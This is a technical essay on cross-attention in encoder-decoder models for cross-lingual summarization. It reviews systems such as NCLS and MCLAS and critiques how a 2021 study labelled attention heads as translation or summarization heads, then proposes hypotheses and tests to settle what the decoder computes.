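# Encoder-decoder attention as a test of whether one decoder performs several tasks at once

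## How an encoder-decoder model attends, and how cross-lingual summarization was trained

Cross-lingual summarization means summarizing a document in a different language, for example writing an English summary of a Chinese news story. It combines two older tasks, translation and summarization, and a neural network can learn it as a single mapping from the document to the foreign-language summary. Such networks usually have an encoder, which processes the document, and a decoder, which generates the summary piece by piece. Through encoder-decoder attention, also called cross-attention, the decoder assigns a weight to every part of the document each time it generates a piece of text.

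Encoder-decoder attention weights are easy to extract and plot, so researchers have used them as evidence of how a decoder works. A 2021 study of cross-lingual summarization interpreted such plots as showing that one decoder translates and summarizes at the same time. Whether the weights can support that conclusion depends on what they measure, how the model was trained, and what information the decoder received.

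### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single Chinese character. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture that every neural summarizer below uses. The Transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the base version. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

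The encoder is a stack of six layers with the same structure. Each layer applies self-attention, where every position collects information from the other positions, and then a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The 2017 design normalizes the total after every addition. Because the steps add, information can travel past a component that contributes nothing, and each component supplies only one term of the sum.

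The decoder also has six layers, but each has three steps: self-attention over the tokens generated so far, cross-attention over the encoder's output, and a feed-forward network. In self-attention, a mask stops each position from reading later ones. After the last layer, a calculation turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the output and runs the decoder again. The encoder runs only once, before the first output token is generated, and its output stays fixed.

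### One attention head

Each attention step contains several heads working in parallel, eight in the base model. Take one cross-attention head at one decoder position. Let $x$ be the decoder's vector there, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the encoder's output vectors, one for each source token. Three learned matrices produce a query, keys and values:

$$q = xW_Q, \qquad k_i = u_iW_K, \qquad v_i = u_iW_V$$

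The query and the keys determine how well the decoder position matches each source position. The values carry the content that the head passes on. The score for source token $i$ is a dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ (64 in the base model), and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

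Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax's gradients become too small for effective training. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the head's result, $z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, is a weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$.

The layer then joins the eight results end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_O$. If we cut $W_O$ into eight blocks of rows, one per head, the same operation becomes a sum over heads:

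$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{8} z^{(h)}W_O^{(h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{8}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(h)}\, v_i^{(h)}\, W_O^{(h)}$$

The attention step adds this to the residual stream. The weight $\alpha$ is one of three factors in each term. A plot of the weights leaves out the other two, the value and the output block.

### Two attention steps, each with its own total

Suppose the source is the French sentence *le chat dort* (three tokens), and the decoder's input so far is a start marker and the word "the". The next word should be "cat". The decoder first applies a self-attention head to its two tokens. If the head's scores are 0 for the start marker and 1 for "the", its weights are 0.27 and 0.73.

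Suppose the next head is a cross-attention head with keys four numbers long, and the dot products of its query with the keys for *le*, *chat* and *dort* are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0), the head's output is about (1.07, 1.33).

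Both sets of weights sum to 1 however much the decoder depends on the source. Scaling the cross-attention head's output block down to a hundredth of its size would nearly remove the French sentence from that head's contribution, but the weights would still be 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The two sets of weights therefore don't show how much the word "cat" depends on the document and how much on the text already written. That comparison would help determine whether a decoder is translating its own earlier output or summarizing the document afresh.

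*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025), a family of open models from Google DeepMind, is an exception because it merges the two steps. Its decoder applies a single softmax to its own tokens and the encoder's output, so the weights on both together add up to 100%. With the scores from the example, the source would get 75% of the weight and the decoder's own text 25%. In a test on a related model, merging the steps reduced the number of parameters by 6.5% and lowered average performance by about 0.3 points. The cross-lingual summarizers of 2019 to 2021 used the older arrangement, in which the weights for each step add up to 100% separately.

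An attention map shows one head's weights for a whole output. It has a row for each output token and a column for each token read, and each row sums to 1. A decoder with six layers of eight heads yields 48 maps for cross-attention and another 48 for self-attention. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) sets out notation for these collections and for averages over any subset of heads and layers. It also points out that the encoder has already mixed information from other words into the vector at each position, so a column labelled *chat* doesn't represent that word alone.

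Most general-purpose language models no longer have cross-attention to map. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the field's move to decoder-only models, where one self-attention module handles both the prompt and the output. They attribute the move more to the success of the GPT models than to any failing of the encoder-decoder design. *T5Gemma 2* is one sign of renewed interest in that design, which still has advantages for structured transformations with a clear separation between input and output, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The design remains common in speech. In March 2026, the AI company Cohere released an encoder-decoder speech recognizer with cross-attention and 2 billion parameters, more than 90% of them in the encoder.

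### Pipelines

Older systems for cross-lingual summarization mostly chained two programs. Some translated the whole document and then summarized the translation, while others summarized the document first and then translated the summary. In the second arrangement, the translator receives only the summary, so it cannot recover anything the summarizer dropped or garbled.

Whether translation or summarization comes first, the first program's errors can carry over into the second program's output. *NCLS* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which moved the task to end-to-end neural training, gives an example of each from one Chinese text. Translating first produced "distribution companies" instead of the correct term, "circulation enterprises". Summarizing first gave the year as 2011 instead of 2012, an error that probably arose in the summarizing step. Summarizing first scored higher in the paper's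 tests, but the comparison was uneven because the translate-first system used an unsupervised summarizer, for lack of training summaries in the target language.

### Neural designs before 2021

Training an end-to-end model requires many documents paired with summaries in another language. No such dataset existed, so Zhu and colleagues built one from ordinary summarization data, in which the document and summary share a language. They machine-translated each summary into the other language and back, then compared the result with the original summary using ROUGE, which scores how many words and word sequences two texts share. If the score was high enough, they kept the document and its translated summary. This produced 364,687 English-to-Chinese training examples from news and 1,693,713 Chinese-to-English examples from microblog posts. Ten volunteers corrected the test sets by hand.

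In this recipe, the target-language summary in each training example is a machine translation of the source-language summary. A model that has the source-language summary available could therefore, in principle, produce the target-language summary by translating it, without using the document.

The basic model, NCLS, never gets the first summary. It is a plain Transformer that takes in the document $D$ in language A and writes the summary in language B. Training adjusts it to maximize the log-probability of each token $y^B_t$ of the reference summary, given the document and the reference tokens before it:

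$$L_{\text{NCLS}} = \sum_{t} \log P(y^B_t \mid y^B_{<t}, D)$$

A second version, NCLS+MS, also uses the summaries in the document's own language (MS stands for monolingual summarization). One encoder feeds two decoders, which write the two summaries side by side, and training maximizes the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{NCLS+MS}} = \sum_{t} \log P(y^A_t \mid y^A_{<t}, D) + \sum_{t} \log P(y^B_t \mid y^B_{<t}, D)$$

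The second term is the unchanged NCLS objective. It is not conditioned on any part of summary A, because decoder B's self-attention covers only the tokens of summary B and its cross-attention covers only the encoder's output, which is computed before either decoder generates a token. If decoder A generates a good phrase for the main event, decoder B cannot attend to it.

Bai, Gao and Huang (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization with Limited Parallel Resources*, explain that independent decoders can't capture how phrases in the two summaries correspond because they share no parameters. That is true, but running the decoders separately is also an obstacle. Even if they had identical parameters, decoder B would have no access to the words of summary A.

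The two decoders do share the encoder, which both terms of the objective train. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain from the second decoder to a better encoder, and a later result fits that explanation. When Bai and colleagues rebuilt both models around an encoder already pretrained on many languages, the second decoder helped little. On the full Chinese-to-English data, it lowered ROUGE-1, the single-word score, from 35.60 to 34.84. The two summaries from NCLS+MS may well agree, but if they do, it is because they come from the same encoding of the document.

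A different approach came from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attend, Translate and Summarize*. They noticed that many words in a cross-lingual summary are direct translations of words in the document, and they gave the decoder a dictionary. At each output step $t$, the model averages the cross-attention weights of all heads in the last layer, which gives one weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ for each source word $x_i$. A bilingual lexicon, extracted from about two million translated sentence pairs, supplies the probability $P_T(x_i \Rightarrow w)$ that $x_i$ translates as $w$. A gate $p_{\text{trans}}$ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the decoder's current state, blends the dictionary's proposals with the decoder's ordinary prediction $P_N$:

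$$P(w) = p_{\text{trans}} \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, P_T(x_i \Rightarrow w) + (1 - p_{\text{trans}})\, P_N(w)$$

For the Chinese word for criminal detention, the lexicon in their illustration gives "detained" a probability of 0.56, "arrested" 0.25 and "interned" 0.19. With a gate of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.6 on that word, the dictionary route adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.56, or about 0.17, to the probability of "detained". The attention weight's influence can be calculated exactly here because the model uses the weight directly in computing the output probability, which an ordinary Transformer does not do. The gate averaged about 0.21 for Chinese to English and 0.15 for English to Chinese. Zhu and colleagues warn against counting every word with a high gate value as a translated word, since the ordinary prediction always contributes to the probability too.

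The ROUGE-2 scores below are for the hand-corrected test sets and are based on shared pairs of words, characters or subwords. NCLS+MT is a variant of NCLS+MS whose second decoder is trained to translate.

| System | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize, then translate (Google) | 16.86 | 13.85 |
| NCLS | 21.93 | 18.72 |
| NCLS+MS | 22.65 | 20.20 |
| NCLS+MT | 22.58 | 22.32 |
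| Attend-translate-summarize | 24.12 | 22.21 |

The step from pipeline to end-to-end training accounts for about five points in each direction. The later refinements add between one and four.

Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning for Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization*, removed the second decoder. Their system, Transum, is a single encoder-decoder that learns translation, monolingual summarization and cross-lingual summarization together. A marker at the start of the input specifies whether to translate or summarize, which let them train on real translations and real summaries alongside the artificial cross-lingual pairs. On a Chinese-to-English headline test, this mixture raised ROUGE-1 from 24.72 to 26.69.

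They also trained the model without the artificial pairs, so it was trained to translate and to summarize but never to do both to the same text. When tested on cross-lingual summarization, it scored 19.20 on the Chinese test, slightly above the 18.82 of a pipeline of two separate models. The pipeline scored higher on the Arabic test, 31.85 to 29.89, and on most of the others. Learning both tasks in one set of parameters did not reliably make the model good at combining them.

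Transum's decoder shares its parameters across tasks but produces only one output per run. It doesn't write a summary in the document's language before writing one in the target language, so its self-attention has no earlier summary to attend to. In MCLAS, the 2021 model of Bai and colleagues, one decoder writes both summaries, one after the other.

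## The 2021 experiment that counted translation heads and summarization heads

MCLAS (Multi-task Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization) treats the two summaries as one output. For a Chinese news item, the decoder writes a Chinese summary, then a separator token, then an English summary. When it writes the English summary, its self-attention also covers the Chinese one. Bai and colleagues tried several extra embeddings to mark the change of language and found that the separator alone worked best. During generation, they also restricted tokens to the vocabulary of the language being written.

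### One objective for two summaries

Let $S^A$ be the first summary, with $n$ tokens, and $S^B$ the second, with $n'$ tokens. Training maximizes

$$L_{\text{MCLAS}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y^A_t \mid y^A_{<t}, D) + \sum_{t=1}^{n'} \log P(y^B_t \mid y^B_{<t}, S^A, D)$$

The first sum also appears in the objective of NCLS+MS, the model with two decoders. The second differs from its counterpart there only in that it is also conditioned on $S^A$. Together, the two sums equal the log-probability of both summaries given the document, ignoring the separator and the end marker.

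Bai and colleagues describe the second sum as two tasks, translating $S^A$ and summarizing $D$ in another language, but the formula has no separate terms for them. If the decoder gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8, the sum is the same whether it used the first summary, the document or both. A decoder that only translated could score well, because the second summaries in the training data are machine translations of the first.

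Training uses the reference text for $S^A$. When the trained model summarizes a new document, it relies on its own first summary, and an error there can pass into the second. Unlike a pipeline's translator, though, the decoder still has access to the document.

Because the model is meant for languages with few cross-lingual examples, Bai and colleagues first trained it on single-language summarization, then fine-tuned it on a small number of documents with both summaries. They initialized the encoder from multilingual BERT, a pretrained model. The decoder has six layers with eight heads each, as in the base Transformer.

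### Scores on three datasets

Two of the datasets came from Zhu and colleagues: Zh2EnSum, with Chinese documents and English summaries, and En2ZhSum, with English documents and Chinese summaries. Bai and colleagues built a third, En2DeSum, by the same method for English documents and German summaries. They trained on each full dataset and on three small random samples of it. The samples ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 examples for Zh2EnSum, from 1,500 to 15,000 for En2ZhSum, and from 2,619 to 25,832 for En2DeSum.

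Each cell below gives the ROUGE-1 score of MCLAS, followed by that of NCLS or NCLS+MS, whichever was higher.

| Training data | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sample | 21.03 / 20.93 | 19.19 / 17.59 | 32.03 / 34.14 |
| Medium sample | 27.84 / 26.86 | 27.22 / 23.60 | 37.28 / 38.95 |
| Largest sample | 30.73 / 29.05 | 30.31 / 25.84 | 38.35 / 40.18 |
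| Full dataset | 35.65 / 35.60 | 36.48 / 31.61 | 42.27 / 44.16 |

MCLAS does clearly best on German, where its lead grows to almost five points. For Chinese to English, its lead is modest on the samples and disappears on the full data. For English to Chinese, it trails by about two points throughout, although its ROUGE-2 score on the full data is slightly higher than that of NCLS (24.60 against 24.28). But MCLAS ranks last on En2ZhSum at every data size when measured by BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's vectors instead of counting shared words.

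Bai and colleagues suspect that unequal summary lengths caused the weak result, because in their view the difference largely breaks the alignment between the languages. In En2ZhSum, the first summary averages 55.21 English words and the second 95.96 Chinese characters, according to Zhu and colleagues. But many Chinese words take two characters, so a ratio of 1.7 is roughly what a complete translation would give, and the weak result still needs an explanation. *Revisiting Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two English-to-Chinese datasets in which human translators produced similar ratios, 1.6 and 2.1.

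In a follow-up from the same group, *Unifying Cross-lingual Summarization and Machine Translation with Compression Rate*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that 688 of the 3,000 test items in Zh2EnSum, the Chinese-to-English dataset, also occur in the training set. Their plain NCLS model scored 49.38 on those items and 34.95 on the rest. A lead of 0.05 on the whole test set could easily come from small differences in memorization.

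The baselines are also rebuilt versions whose scores differ from the originals, so only scores within the same paper can be safely compared. Zhu and colleagues had reported 39.80 for their own NCLS on Chinese to English, higher than any score in that column of the table, and 36.83 on English to Chinese, much lower than the rebuilt version's score.

Shorter summaries seem to be part of the reason MCLAS won where it did. After training on the largest German sample, its summaries averaged 8.46 in length, compared with 8.79 for the references and 13.37 for both baselines. ROUGE, as used here, balances recall (how much of the reference the summary covers) against precision (how much of the summary is in the reference), so it penalizes padding. The effect appears in the English summaries that the same model generates first. They had lower recall than those of a model trained only on English summarization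 (46.88 versus 58.37) but higher precision (46.31 versus 30.45).

Seven graduate students rated 60 Chinese-to-English examples and also judged MCLAS best for conciseness. With the largest sample, they rated it above even the reference summaries on conciseness. They rated it slightly below NCLS on informativeness in two of the three settings. Bai and colleagues think the summaries are the right length because the languages interact, with the second summary building on a fairly precise first one. That is possible, but we can't tell from any of these scores whether the decoder translated.

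### Sorting 96 heads

In one published example, a Chinese news item reports a collision in the Zhengdong New District of Zhengzhou, in Henan province. MCLAS's Chinese summary places the accident in "Zhengdong New District, Henan", and its English summary places it in "zhengzhou, henan province". Bai and colleagues present the two summaries as well aligned, but the name Zhengzhou appears in the document and not in the Chinese summary. The output alone doesn't show whether the decoder took the name from the document while writing the English, learned in training that Zhengdong goes with Zhengzhou, or simply mistranslated the name of the district.

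Bai and colleagues examined the decoder's attention heads to find out how the decoder works. They hypothesized that it implicitly translates the first summary into the second, and that it also summarizes the document in both languages. They plotted attention maps from models trained on En2ZhSum, where the document and first summary are in English and the second summary is in Chinese, and sorted the heads by the patterns in the plots. They called this method "probing", although they didn't train a classifier as a probe.

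Each of the 48 self-attention maps has the two summaries, joined end to end, on both axes. Each of the 48 cross-attention maps has the joined summaries on one axis and the document on the other.

| Attention step | Label | Where the weight goes | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Translation | From a word of the second summary to its counterpart in the first | 23 |
| Self-attention | Local | To a few words just before the current one | 19 |
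| Self-attention | Self | To the current word itself | 12 |
| Cross-attention | Summarization | To important parts of the document during both summaries | 28 |
| Cross-attention | Translation | To the document during the first summary only | 20 |

The self-attention labels add up to 54 because at least six of the 48 heads fit two types. The cross-attention labels add up to 48, so each head there received one label.

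Bai and colleagues infer from the 23 self-attention heads that the decoder is translating the first summary into the second, and from the 28 summarization heads that it also summarizes the document while writing the second summary. The 20 cross-attention heads that "focus on nothing" during the second summary are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues speculate that these weaken the link to the document and so leave room for translation. They conclude that the decoder "simultaneously conducts translation and summarization" because both types of head exist. They make a stronger claim in the abstract than in the analysis, writing that the heads and the generated summaries verify that the model learned the interactions well.

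In summarizing their self-attention counts, Bai and colleagues mistakenly write that "most of the heads are translation heads". Translation heads are the largest group, but they make up only 23 of the 48 heads (47.9%). Including the cross-attention heads brings the count to 43 of 96, which is also less than half.

Using the same label for both kinds of head is a bigger problem. A self-attention translation head connects a Chinese word with an English one, which at least looks like a step in translating. A cross-attention head is called a translation head because it stops attending to the document after the separator, even though its weights must still add up to 1 and so have to fall somewhere. Nothing in its attention map has to do with translation. Calling it a translation head presupposes that the capacity freed from the document is used for translating.

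### Weak points in the design

En2ZhSum is an odd choice. MCLAS did worst against the baselines on this dataset, so its maps can't explain why the method helped on German. And if the poor scores arose because unequal lengths largely break the alignment between the languages in En2ZhSum, a model trained on it is a poor choice for showing that the decoder has learned to align them. Bai and colleagues also don't specify how many examples the plotted model was trained on, although they use the analysis to explain success with little data.

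They gave no threshold for any of the labels, so they sorted the heads by eye. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which they cite as a precedent, used stricter criteria. A head counted as positional only if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. It counted as syntactic only if it found grammatically related words at least 10% more accurately than a simple rule that always picks the most common relative position. The comparison matters because the rule can be almost as accurate as the head. In a model trained on English-to-Russian translation, the best head for getting from a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time, and the rule was right 72% of the time.

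MCLAS needs a baseline like this because its two summaries present the same facts in much the same order. A head that always attended to the same relative position in the first summary, regardless of the words there, would often attend to the right word or one near it. Its attention plot would show the diagonal line expected from a translation head.

A similar doubt applies to the summarization heads. Bai and colleagues note that important information in news stories tends to come near the beginning, and they cropped their cross-attention plots to the "informative part" of the document, describing the rest as blank. A head that favoured the first few sentences of any document would therefore look just like a head that picks out important information. The cropping also prevents readers from checking the 20 heads whose maps seem empty during the second summary.

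Even a head that finds the important words may not be summarizing. According to the follow-up study, En2ZhSum is fairly extractive, so its summaries tend to reuse the document's words. Suppose the decoder is about to write the Chinese word for "police" and a cross-attention head points to "police" in the document. By the definition above, this counts towards classifying the head as a summarization head. But the head may be supplying a word to translate, much as the cross-attention weights do in the 2020 model with the built-in dictionary. The two labels depend on where and when a head points, not on what the decoder does with the information.

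"Important parts" has no definition in the study. A more recent paper contains a quantity that could have served. Cai and Yuan (2024), in *CAR-Transformer*, average the cross-attention weight that each document token $i$ receives over all $T$ tokens of the output:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{t,i}$$

They use this average in training, to bring a cross-lingual summarizer's attention closer to that of a single-language one. Doing the same calculation separately for each of the two summaries that MCLAS writes would give each head two attention profiles of the document. Similar profiles would indicate a summarization head, and a large difference would indicate a head whose behaviour changes at the separator. Anyone could then repeat the count using a stated cut-off.

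Bai and colleagues say that the heads "behave similarly across different samples", but the reader has to trust them on this, because they do not report how many documents they looked at or any measure of how similar the maps were. They were more careful with the human ratings, for which they reported how closely the seven students agreed. Agreement was limited, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

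Bai and colleagues did not use NCLS+MS as a control, though it would have been a good one. They had trained it on the same data, and its second decoder cannot translate from the first summary. That decoder's cross-attention maps would show how its heads attend when the document is its only source. If about 40% of the heads also seemed empty, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that such heads make room for translation, whereas finding hardly any would give the idea some support.

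The analysis also relies only on plots. The two studies that Bai and colleagues cite as precedents, by Voita and colleagues and by Michel, Levy and Neubig (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, 2019), also removed heads and measured the effect on the model's performance. Without that test, the analysis can't rule out that a head with a clear diagonal contributes almost nothing.

Bai and colleagues assume that the decoder translates "only if" the two summaries align well. Alignment is then necessary for translation, but finding it doesn't prove that the decoder translates. A head might locate the current word's counterpart in the first summary just to track which facts the second summary has already covered, while the wording comes from the document.

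Recent work on language models defines translation heads more strictly. *Translation Heads* (2026) uses the term for heads selected by their causal effect on the translation. Even these heads may not be specific to translation. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing the heads that most influenced translation reduced its quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions.

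### What the maps establish, and what came after

Despite these reservations, the maps do show a few things about this model. Many self-attention heads connect positions in the second summary with matching positions in the first, so the first summary's content can reach the second. More than half of the cross-attention heads still give weight to the same parts of the document after the separator, so the document's content can reach the second summary too. The 20 heads that change at the separator show that the decoder's queries differ between the two summaries, even though the same parameters produce both.

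Self-attention and cross-attention weights have separate totals, so the counts of 23 heads of one kind and 28 of the other don't show how much information travels along each route or which source matters more.

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that repeated or tested the head counts. Later papers mostly mention MCLAS for its training method. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unifying Multi-Lingual and Cross-Lingual Summarization*, list it with other multi-task systems and compare their own models by ROUGE and BERTScore. Bai and colleagues' follow-up on compression rates does not use MCLAS as a baseline. Cai and Yuan, who cite the 2021 study, still wrote three years later that it may not be possible to fully explain why extra tasks help cross-lingual summarization.

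Chen and colleagues did reuse the method itself, fine-tuning mBART-50, a multilingual encoder-decoder, to write an English summary of an English conversation and then a summary in Chinese, French or Ukrainian. On everyday dialogues, this scored an average ROUGE-1 of 36.29, against 37.57 for writing the foreign-language summary directly. On meetings, the scores were 26.84 and 27.77. Writing both summaries did better in only one of the six comparisons, Ukrainian summaries of meetings. The test did not fully repeat MCLAS, because it used at most 400 training examples and skipped the initial training on single-language summaries for this model. Still, it shows that writing one summary first does not always improve the second.

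In another experiment, which bears more directly on the head counts, Chen and colleagues compared a translator that received only a source-language summary with one that also received the document. On XSAMSum, a dialogue dataset whose foreign summaries are translations of English ones, adding the document did not help. ROUGE-1 was 43.5 with the document and 43.8 without it for Chinese, and 46.2 either way for German. They concluded that the summaries in such datasets do not rely on the source text and that producing them is more of a translation task.

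They did not run this comparison on En2ZhSum, but its summaries are also translations. In a sample of 100 training items, two expert translators found translation errors in 47. Of the 49 errors they classified, 37 were of kinds that checking the document could have resolved, such as choosing the wrong sense of a word. To reproduce a reference with such an error, a decoder has to follow the first summary even where the document supports a different translation. The 28 summarization heads may therefore put their attention weight on a document that has little influence on the second summary.

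## What "several tasks at once" means and what each hypothesis predicts

Bai and colleagues concluded that their decoder translates and summarizes "simultaneously". Doing several tasks at once can refer to any of three quite different abilities, and whether the attention maps could support the conclusion depends on which one is meant.

### One task per request, tasks in sequence, tasks combined

In the weakest sense of "several tasks at once", a model has learned several tasks but performs only one per request. Transum, with its task marker, works this way. *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (Sperber, Setiawan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar model for spoken English. Its single encoder and decoder can transcribe and translate the speech, but they generate the transcript and the translation separately, so neither can influence the other.

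A model can also perform tasks one after another within one output, as MCLAS does. The speech study tests a similar model, whose decoder writes the transcript and then the translation. This model and the version with separate outputs both have 106 million parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of producing the outputs in sequence. Human raters rated how well the English transcripts and German translations matched on a scale from 1 to 4. The separate outputs scored 2.78, the sequential ones 2.88, and a pipeline of two models 3.12. The gain from sequential output may be small because these decoders were recurrent networks, which carry the transcript forward in a running memory, whereas MCLAS has self-attention, which gives it direct access to every word of its first summary.

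In the strongest sense of "several tasks at once", a model combines tasks to predict a single token. The probability of the next English word would then depend on both the document and a Chinese word in the first summary.

The 2021 claim holds in the weakest sense, because MCLAS always writes both summaries. The output shows that it writes them one after the other, but not whether the second step is translation or another round of summarizing. The word "simultaneously" in the claim suggests the strongest sense.

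In an intermediate case, a decoder might take the death toll from the first summary and the city's name from the document. The second summary would then draw on both sources, although no single word would. Telling these cases apart requires tests on individual tokens.

### The hypotheses as equations

As before, $D$ is the document, $S^A$ the first summary and $S^B$ the second. The trained decoder defines a probability $P(S^B \mid S^A, D)$. According to the cascade hypothesis, the document makes no difference to it once the words of the first summary are fixed:

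$$P(S^B \mid S^A, D) = P(S^B \mid S^A)$$

According to the direct hypothesis, the first summary makes no difference once the document is fixed:

$$P(S^B \mid S^A, D) = P(S^B \mid D)$$

Under the joint hypothesis, neither equation holds. Under the cascade hypothesis, MCLAS summarizes and then translates, one task at a time. Under the direct hypothesis, it summarizes the document twice, once in each language.

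Each equation is a statement of conditional independence. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) identifies the cascade equation as an assumption behind speech translation pipelines, where a recording replaces the document and a transcript replaces the first summary. If two recordings have the same transcript, a pipeline has to translate them identically. This can cause errors with a sentence like "this is my niece, Lucy", which may introduce Lucy or be addressed to her, depending on the intonation. Japanese needs a different sentence for each meaning. *Whisper-UT* (2025) describes a speech translation system that drops the assumption by conditioning on both the recording and the transcript.

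MCLAS also has access to both sources, but that doesn't show that it uses both. Sperber and Paulik point out that a model conditioned on the recording and a written transcript generalizes the pipeline, so with proper training it should never do worse. Such a model could match the pipeline by ignoring the recording. Similarly, the training objective of MCLAS is compatible with all three hypotheses.

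The training data don't show which hypothesis is correct either. The second summaries are machine translations of the first, so the data satisfy the cascade equation by construction. But each document normally comes with only one first summary, so the first summary hardly varies for a given document, and the examples also satisfy the direct equation. Training somewhat favors using the first summary, because it identifies which of many possible summaries the decoder has to reproduce. Still, the hypotheses have to be claims about what the trained model computes, including when the document and the first summary disagree.

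Different hypotheses can also be true of different tokens. To test one token, we replace $S^B$ with $y^B_t$ and also condition on the earlier words of the second summary. Both equations may hold for a word like "of", which the decoder can often predict from the English it has already written. A useful test therefore needs words that carry content, such as names and numbers.

### Three paths from the document to a word

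The document can influence a word of the second summary by three paths:

1. **The word path.** The document affects which words the decoder writes in the first summary, and the decoder later attends to those words.
2. **The state path.** While writing the first summary, the decoder uses cross-attention to add document content to its internal state at each position. Self-attention can retrieve that content during the second summary.
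3. **The late path.** Cross-attention reads the document again at the current word. Earlier words of the second summary can pass on what they read too.

The state path is easy to overlook because attention maps label each position with a word. Consider position $j$ in the first summary. On entering the decoder, its vector $h_j^{(0)}$ contains only the word and its position. The first layer then adds the results of its three steps. Leaving out normalization,

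$$h_j^{(1)} = h_j^{(0)} + \text{self}_j + \text{cross}_j(D) + \text{ff}_j$$

where the last term comes from the feed-forward network. In the second layer, a self-attention head computes its value for that position as $v_j = h_j^{(1)}W_V$, which includes content from $D$. The 8 self-attention heads in the first layer run before any cross-attention, so they can carry only words and positions from the first summary. The 40 heads in later layers can also carry document content that the decoder never put into words.

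This adds another explanation for the Zhengzhou example, in which the document and the English summary name the city but the Chinese summary doesn't. The decoder may have attended to "Zhengzhou" in the document while writing "Zhengdong New District, Henan" in Chinese, and stored the name in its states at those positions. A self-attention head could then retrieve it by attending from the English "zhengzhou" back to "Zhengdong". On an attention map, this would look like a translation head matching two place names, although the city's name came from the document.

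Nobody has tested whether MCLAS does this, but a speech model shows that such a path can carry enough information from the source to produce a second output. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2019) describes a translator whose second stage receives only the weighted averages of the encoded audio that the first decoder computed while transcribing, not the transcript's words. On Spanish telephone calls, the model scored 35.31 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. A pipeline scored 32.45, and a model translating directly from the audio scored 35.30. However, the researchers designed and trained their model to work this way, so the result doesn't show that MCLAS makes much use of the state path.

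The path also means that a model called a "cascade" can violate the cascade equation. *Tied Multitask Learning for Neural Speech Translation* (Anastasopoulos and Chiang, 2018) uses the word for a model whose second decoder attends only to the states of the first, but those states may contain information about the recording that is missing from the transcript. The paper's "triangle" model adds a second attention, to the encoded audio. *Dual-decoder Transformer for Joint Automatic Speech Recognition and Multilingual Speech Translation* (2020) treats both designs, along with fully independent decoders, as special cases of a model whose two decoders can attend to each other.

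The table shows which paths are open in several designs.

| Design | Word path | State path | Late path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize, then translate | Open | Closed | Closed |
| NCLS+MS | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Cascade of Anastasopoulos and Chiang | Open | Open | Closed |
| Triangle | Open | Open | Open |
| MCLAS | Open | Open | Open |

Anastasopoulos and Chiang also give an early example of using attention weights to judge how much a decoder relies on each of its sources. They plotted the triangle model's attention for one sentence in Mboshi, a language of Congo-Brazzaville. They concluded that the translation decoder gets most of its context from the transcript decoder, because the weights there were higher. But if the weights for each source are normalized separately, as is usual, higher individual weights only show that the attention falls on fewer positions. Even if the conclusion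 is right, that context may include what the transcript decoder had read from the audio.

### What each hypothesis predicts

In the table below, the predictions for attention maps and head removal assume that the state path carries nothing, but those for edited inputs don't.

| Test on the second summary | Cascade | Direct | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention to the first summary | Present | Not needed | Present |
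| Cross-attention to relevant parts of the document | Not needed | Present | Present |
| Block self-attention to the first summary | Large loss | Little change | Some loss |
| Block cross-attention after the separator | Little change | Large loss | Some loss |
| Edit the document, keep the first summary | No change | Follows the document | Probabilities shift |
| Edit the first summary, keep the document | Follows the first summary | No change | Probabilities shift |

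Attention to a source can be present even when it isn't needed, because a head can attend to the source and contribute almost nothing. The state path makes the attention maps even harder to interpret.

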